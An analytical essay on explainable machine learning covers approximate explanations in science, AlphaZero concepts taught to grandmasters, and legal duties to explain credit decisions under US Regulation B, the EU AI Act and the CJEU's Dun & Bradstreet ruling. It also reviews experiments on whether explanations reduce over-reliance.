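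The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use simple models instead of explaining complex ones, because a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would duplicate it, and any shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere. Räz agrees when simple models predict equally well, as recent results suggest they often do on tabular data. When a simple model predicts worse, Räz points out, it represents the world less accurately, so using it moves the inaccuracy from the explanation to the model. Suppressors can also make a simple model easy to misread, even if its workings are easy to follow.

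### Approximate explanations tested by experiment

Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true but letting understanding rest on simplified models. Researchers can use such a model without believing anything false if they know where it is inaccurate, as physicists do when they ignore friction.

Oh defends post hoc explanations with the same idea, which Oh calls "bounded factivity". An explanation may be only approximately true of the model if its author states its limits and if it leads to claims about nature that experiments can refute. Oh accepts a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, and concludes that researchers should use methods designed for a specific task.

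Oh's case study is a project by Klein and colleagues on pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. They stained the tissue with six markers, trained networks to recognise the disease, and used attention and attribution maps to see which parts of the tissue the networks relied on. Most thinking about this disease centres on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network relied instead on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The maps also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain all three of these hormone-producing cell types.

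Klein and colleagues then turned what they saw into quantities anyone could measure, such as the distance in micrometres from an islet to the nearest fat cells. They used a statistical model to compare these measurements between groups, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and differences in staining. Islets in people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, which suggests substances from the fat cells might affect the islets.

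This is a persuasive example of how to use an explanation that may be inaccurate. Once the researchers had defined the distance, the result did not depend on whether the maps were faithful, and a feature that only cancelled noise would probably have shown no difference between the groups. The evidence would be strongest if the measurements came from patients other than those whose images suggested the idea. The result is also only an association, so it does not establish whether the fat cells do any harm.

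For the same reason, the case supports less than Oh claims. It justifies using explanations as a source of hypotheses, but a lucky guess could also supply a hypothesis, and the knowledge comes from the measurements. Oh also argues that trusting an explanation with "some fidelity" to a model is no different in principle from trusting a simple model with some fidelity to the world. But a post hoc explanation of nature can go wrong in two places, because the explanation can misrepresent the model and the model can misrepresent nature. Oh acknowledges that the argument relies mainly on a single case and that "bounded factivity" doesn't yet have measurable criteria. Without such criteria, nobody can say when an approximation is too rough to count.

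### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

In the diabetes study, experts could at least read the result in their own vocabulary, but some of what a model has learned may have no name. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have, and tested them by trying to teach them.

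AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a direction in the network's activations. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected one. In other words, the concept is more strongly present all along the line that AlphaZero wants to play. (For things AlphaZero tries to avoid, the sign is the other way round.) Three filters then removed most of the candidates:

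1. The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. They tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions of that kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's own games than from games between people. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

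The study taught four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the teaching. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
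|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. A grandmaster called part of another plan for the same concept "not natural".

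A test of plausibility would have rejected these ideas, since some of the best players in the world looked at the positions and preferred something else. Yet those players could learn to use the ideas. An idea can therefore be intelligible to experts without matching what they already think, and it can take some study to find out which ideas are intelligible.

The numbers are small. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. An ordinary standard error can't be that low, because whole-number changes that fit these results give at least 0.3. The gain still looks larger than luck alone would produce, but by much less than the paper suggests.

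There was also no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions, so the players might just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for such moves anyway. The early version of AlphaZero did learn more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which is good evidence that the examples had something in common.

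Some players resisted the lesson. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. It also describes a player who found the right move before the lesson on one concept, roughly that space can be worth more than material, and missed one afterwards.

A "correct" answer in this study is AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well people learned to agree with the program. Other engines or actual games could test whether those moves are the best ones. It is also unclear what exactly the players learned. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle in words but warn that the description may not capture it, and they concede that a reader may not see what the concept's examples have in common. The grandmasters had learned to anticipate some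 of AlphaZero's consequences, as de Regt's account of understanding requires, though no one had stated the idea.

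## What decisions about people require

Unlike a scientist, a loan applicant usually can't test a doubtful explanation with new measurements before relying on it, because the bank holds the model, writes the explanation and chooses what to send her.

Several people may want an explanation of the same loan refusal, for different purposes. The applicant needs a short, true account of her own case so that she can correct a mistake in her record, improve her chances or contest the decision. The loan officer, like a doctor given a suggested diagnosis, has to decide whether to rely on the model's output or override it, and needs some sign of whether the output is right. An auditor looks at thousands of decisions to verify that the model complies with the law and that the reasons the bank sends out match what the model did. Formulas and code suit an auditor well. A judge settling a dispute between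 the applicant and the bank needs evidence that doesn't require trusting either of them.

### The American duty to give reasons

Since 1976, US law has required lenders that refuse credit to state their "principal reasons". Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues quote a further rule that a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

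Lenders often use a form that lists common reasons, but the regulation doesn't let them tick the nearest one if it wasn't the factor they used. According to the regulation's appendix, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

American law clearly requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to be accurate, but it requires much less to make them understandable. The CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. A notice may therefore say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

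The duty has survived recent changes. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance confirming that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues note that the agency withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much else, but that the underlying rules still stand. A new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will stop using statistical analyses of such results under the credit law.

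Accurate notices can't replace those analyses. If a model lowers people's scores because of their postal code, a notice that names the postal code is accurate for each of them, but nobody could tell from one notice that the model rejects one ethnic group far more often than another.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They must also cover the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable".

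Under Article 14, the developer of a system has to enable the people who oversee it to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such output, and override it. A prediction test like Hase and Bansal's could measure whether overseers interpret the output correctly, but the article doesn't require any test.

Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording requires intelligibility and doesn't mention accuracy, though a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*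 (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, holds that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That reading would require accuracy too, because people given inaccurate reasons can't challenge the ones the system used.

Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore seems to have applied since 2 August 2026.

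In practice, that right to an explanation may still apply to very few systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly, and this exemption appears to cover Article 86. If so, a bank could keep using an unchanged scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

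Before the AI Act passed, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked in an opinion piece what the Act's new right to an explanation would add if the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contained one. Article 86, which creates the new right, applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It probably adds most for decisions in which a person takes part, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing.

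### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good.

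A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what else the firm had to disclose to CK. The expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to give her a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

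The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must also be accurate. If the real profiling differed from the account CK received, the firm has to explain the real profiling. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to check that the explanation is true, since otherwise a company could send her anything. The Court did not expressly grant her this, but pointed to her separate right to check that the personal data are correct.

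Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company must then give the protected information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that normally denied access in such cases. The Court did not say whether the authority must also test the explanation against the model. The authority should do so, because the person affected cannot. If the explanation is a counterfactual, the authority would only have to rerun the model on the changed record.

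### How one bank would choose its reasons

A duty to give the principal reasons doesn't determine which reasons are principal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for writing refusal notices, and for which the bank later sought a patent. It works in four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
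2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. Average the results over every possible order of switching.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The third step is a form of Shapley value. Risk here means log-odds, a rescaled probability in which separate effects can add up.

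Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure in their three-part account of faithfulness. An evaluator replaces a random group of factors, D, with the reference's values, and records how far the risk falls and what share of the notice's named factors D contains. The notice's score is the correlation between the two:

Faith(N) = Corr(s(x) − s(x∖D), |N ∩ D| / k)

N is the set of k named factors, and s(x∖D) is the risk after the replacement. With m factors in total, the probability of choosing a particular D is proportional to 1/[C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)], where C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the formula ranks all notices of the same length exactly as the bank's averages do. The formula makes explicit the choice of reference profile and the choice of how groups of factors share the credit for a joint effect.

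In the toy loan formula, the main reason for a refusal depends on the reference. The applicant's total is 58 (an income of 50 plus twice a balance of 4), and she needs 78. Suppose that people who only just get a loan have an average income of 62 and an average balance of 8. Compared with them, she loses 12 points on income and 8 on her balance, so income is the main reason. Compared with a wealthy customer who has an income of 80 and a balance of 30, she loses 30 points on income and 52 on her balance, so the balance is the main reason, and this calculation is as correct as the first.

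Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference close to the approval line. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and is supposed to show her where she fell short of qualifying. One example method in the official interpretation compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

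This is a good argument from the purpose of the notice, but the regulation supports it less firmly. A lender can instead follow the interpretation's other example, which compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. She loses more on her balance than on income when compared with the toy example's average applicant, so the balance comes first again.

The setting gives less guidance on joint effects. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

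| Factor | Average contribution | Fall in risk if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. That notice scores 0.69 on the correlation formula, while one naming the other two factors scores 0.43. Suppose the applicant's risk is 3.5 above the bank's limit and the figure recorded for her use of credit is a clerical error. Correcting the error would get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to look for it. Correcting only one of the factors it names would not be enough.

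Ranking factors by the right-hand column doesn't always solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one of them leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would score zero, although together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law leaves the choice of ranking open. Dividing up joint effects avoids counting them twice, but a different ranking may be better for helping applicants find errors, and a bank that uses the averages should have to justify them. It would be sensible for the bank also to name any factor that could reverse the refusal by itself, which a program can find by changing one factor at a time.

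### Four views of what people are owed

BEUC and the Court of Justice both start from what the affected person can do with an explanation, which puts intelligibility first. People can't contest reasons they don't understand, and an accurate formula that CK couldn't read wouldn't have helped her. Helping people contest automated decisions is a better goal than helping the public accept them, which some people also want from explanations, because an explanation that reconciles someone to a wrong decision does harm. But to contest a decision, people need the true reasons for it. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it gave CK nothing to contest because it didn't explain why the assessment had gone against her.

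Others give priority to checking, because the party that explains has interests of its own. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that in most legal settings the provider and the receiver of an explanation want different things, and that explanation methods leave enough room for choice that a provider can pick a result that suits it. In the toy loan example, a bank that would rather not discuss its income rule can simply choose the wealthy reference and truthfully report the balance. Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanation methods are unsuitable for laws that require explanations.

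That conclusion seems too broad. A regulator could require lenders to fix the reference and the ranking rule in advance and use them for every applicant, which would remove most of the lenders' discretion. Shanklin and colleagues identify the choices such a requirement would have to cover. The argument about motives is still sound, so someone other than the bank has to be able to run the check.

Rudin recommends using models simple enough to be their own explanation, which would prevent the problem. Her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) includes a model that predicts rearrest from a few rules about age, sex and past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses far more information. Complicated scoring sheets also make typing errors more likely, and these are hard to notice in a model that nobody can follow.

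This case is strong for decisions about people, because an auditor could check every notice against a short formula. But a simple model doesn't determine which reasons to give. Even with the very simple toy formula, the main reason changed with the reference. A company can also keep a simple formula secret, and under the Court's ruling a formula may still be too complex to count as an explanation.

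The remaining view is that explanations matter less than tests of how a system behaves. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients come to trust a pacemaker by checking their pulse. Shen defines trust by a "contract", which states the inputs a model will face, the tasks that matter and what counts as success. How far to trust the model is then a probability:

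P(the model succeeds on the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

The evidence can come from trials on new kinds of data or from mathematical proofs. Shen calls each piece of evidence a behaviour certificate and wants people to score it for correctness, relevance to the contract and understandability. Shen argues that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Explanations can add a problem, because people must then decide whether to trust them. Shen accepts that explanations have advantages, such as needing less data and working better when nobody can state the contract fully.

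This approach suits auditors well. An auditor who wants to know whether ethnicity affects decisions learns more by changing that entry in 10,000 records and counting how many decisions change than by reading 10,000 explanations. The approach is less useful to an applicant, because a model that is right 99% of the time may still have been wrong about her. Shen also distinguishes trust in a model from trust in the company that uses it and focuses on the model, but disputes over credit usually involve both. For example, a bank could submit one model for testing and use another to make decisions.

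Shen's condition would help applicants if it extended to them. An applicant who could change details in her own record and run the scoring model on it could produce the counterfactuals the Court described, and wouldn't have to take the bank's word for them. Lenders would worry that people might work out the formula and game it. Limiting the number of runs would reduce that risk, or an authority could run the model for the applicant.

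### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The loan officer and the doctor instead need to notice when the model is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve such decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. For example, if a program draws a route out of a maze, anyone can follow the line to see whether it reaches the exit. This check doesn't depend on how the program found the route, so an explanation can be useful in this way without being faithful. Fok and Weld think that most decisions don't allow such easy checks, whatever the method of explanation, and that this is why so many experiments have found no benefit from explanations.

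In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test a similar idea in five studies with 731 participants. Explanations that made checking much easier, as in difficult mazes, made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but those that saved little effort made little difference. This suggests that, at least for tasks like mazes where anyone can confirm the answer on the spot, people skip explanations partly because reading them isn't worth the effort, which a designer can change.

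Medical decisions seldom come with a specification against which to check an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed them. Without help, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with pictures that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the pictures. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the pictures helped clinicians notice the bias. The clinicians judged written cases online, and might be more careful with real patients.

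Written explanations can increase over-reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit Fok and Weld's theory, because people can check a source and have reason to doubt an explanation that contradicts itself. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, but this is therefore unlikely to be enough unless they also have something to check.

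A loan officer has very little evidence for checking a prediction when it is made, because nobody can yet confirm whether an applicant would repay over the next five years. People can check the information that went into the decision, and the applicant is often the best person to do it. She knows, for example, whether she missed two payments last spring. In the credit-notice example, only she would recognise the error in her recorded use of credit, but the bank's ranking leaves that factor out of her notice.
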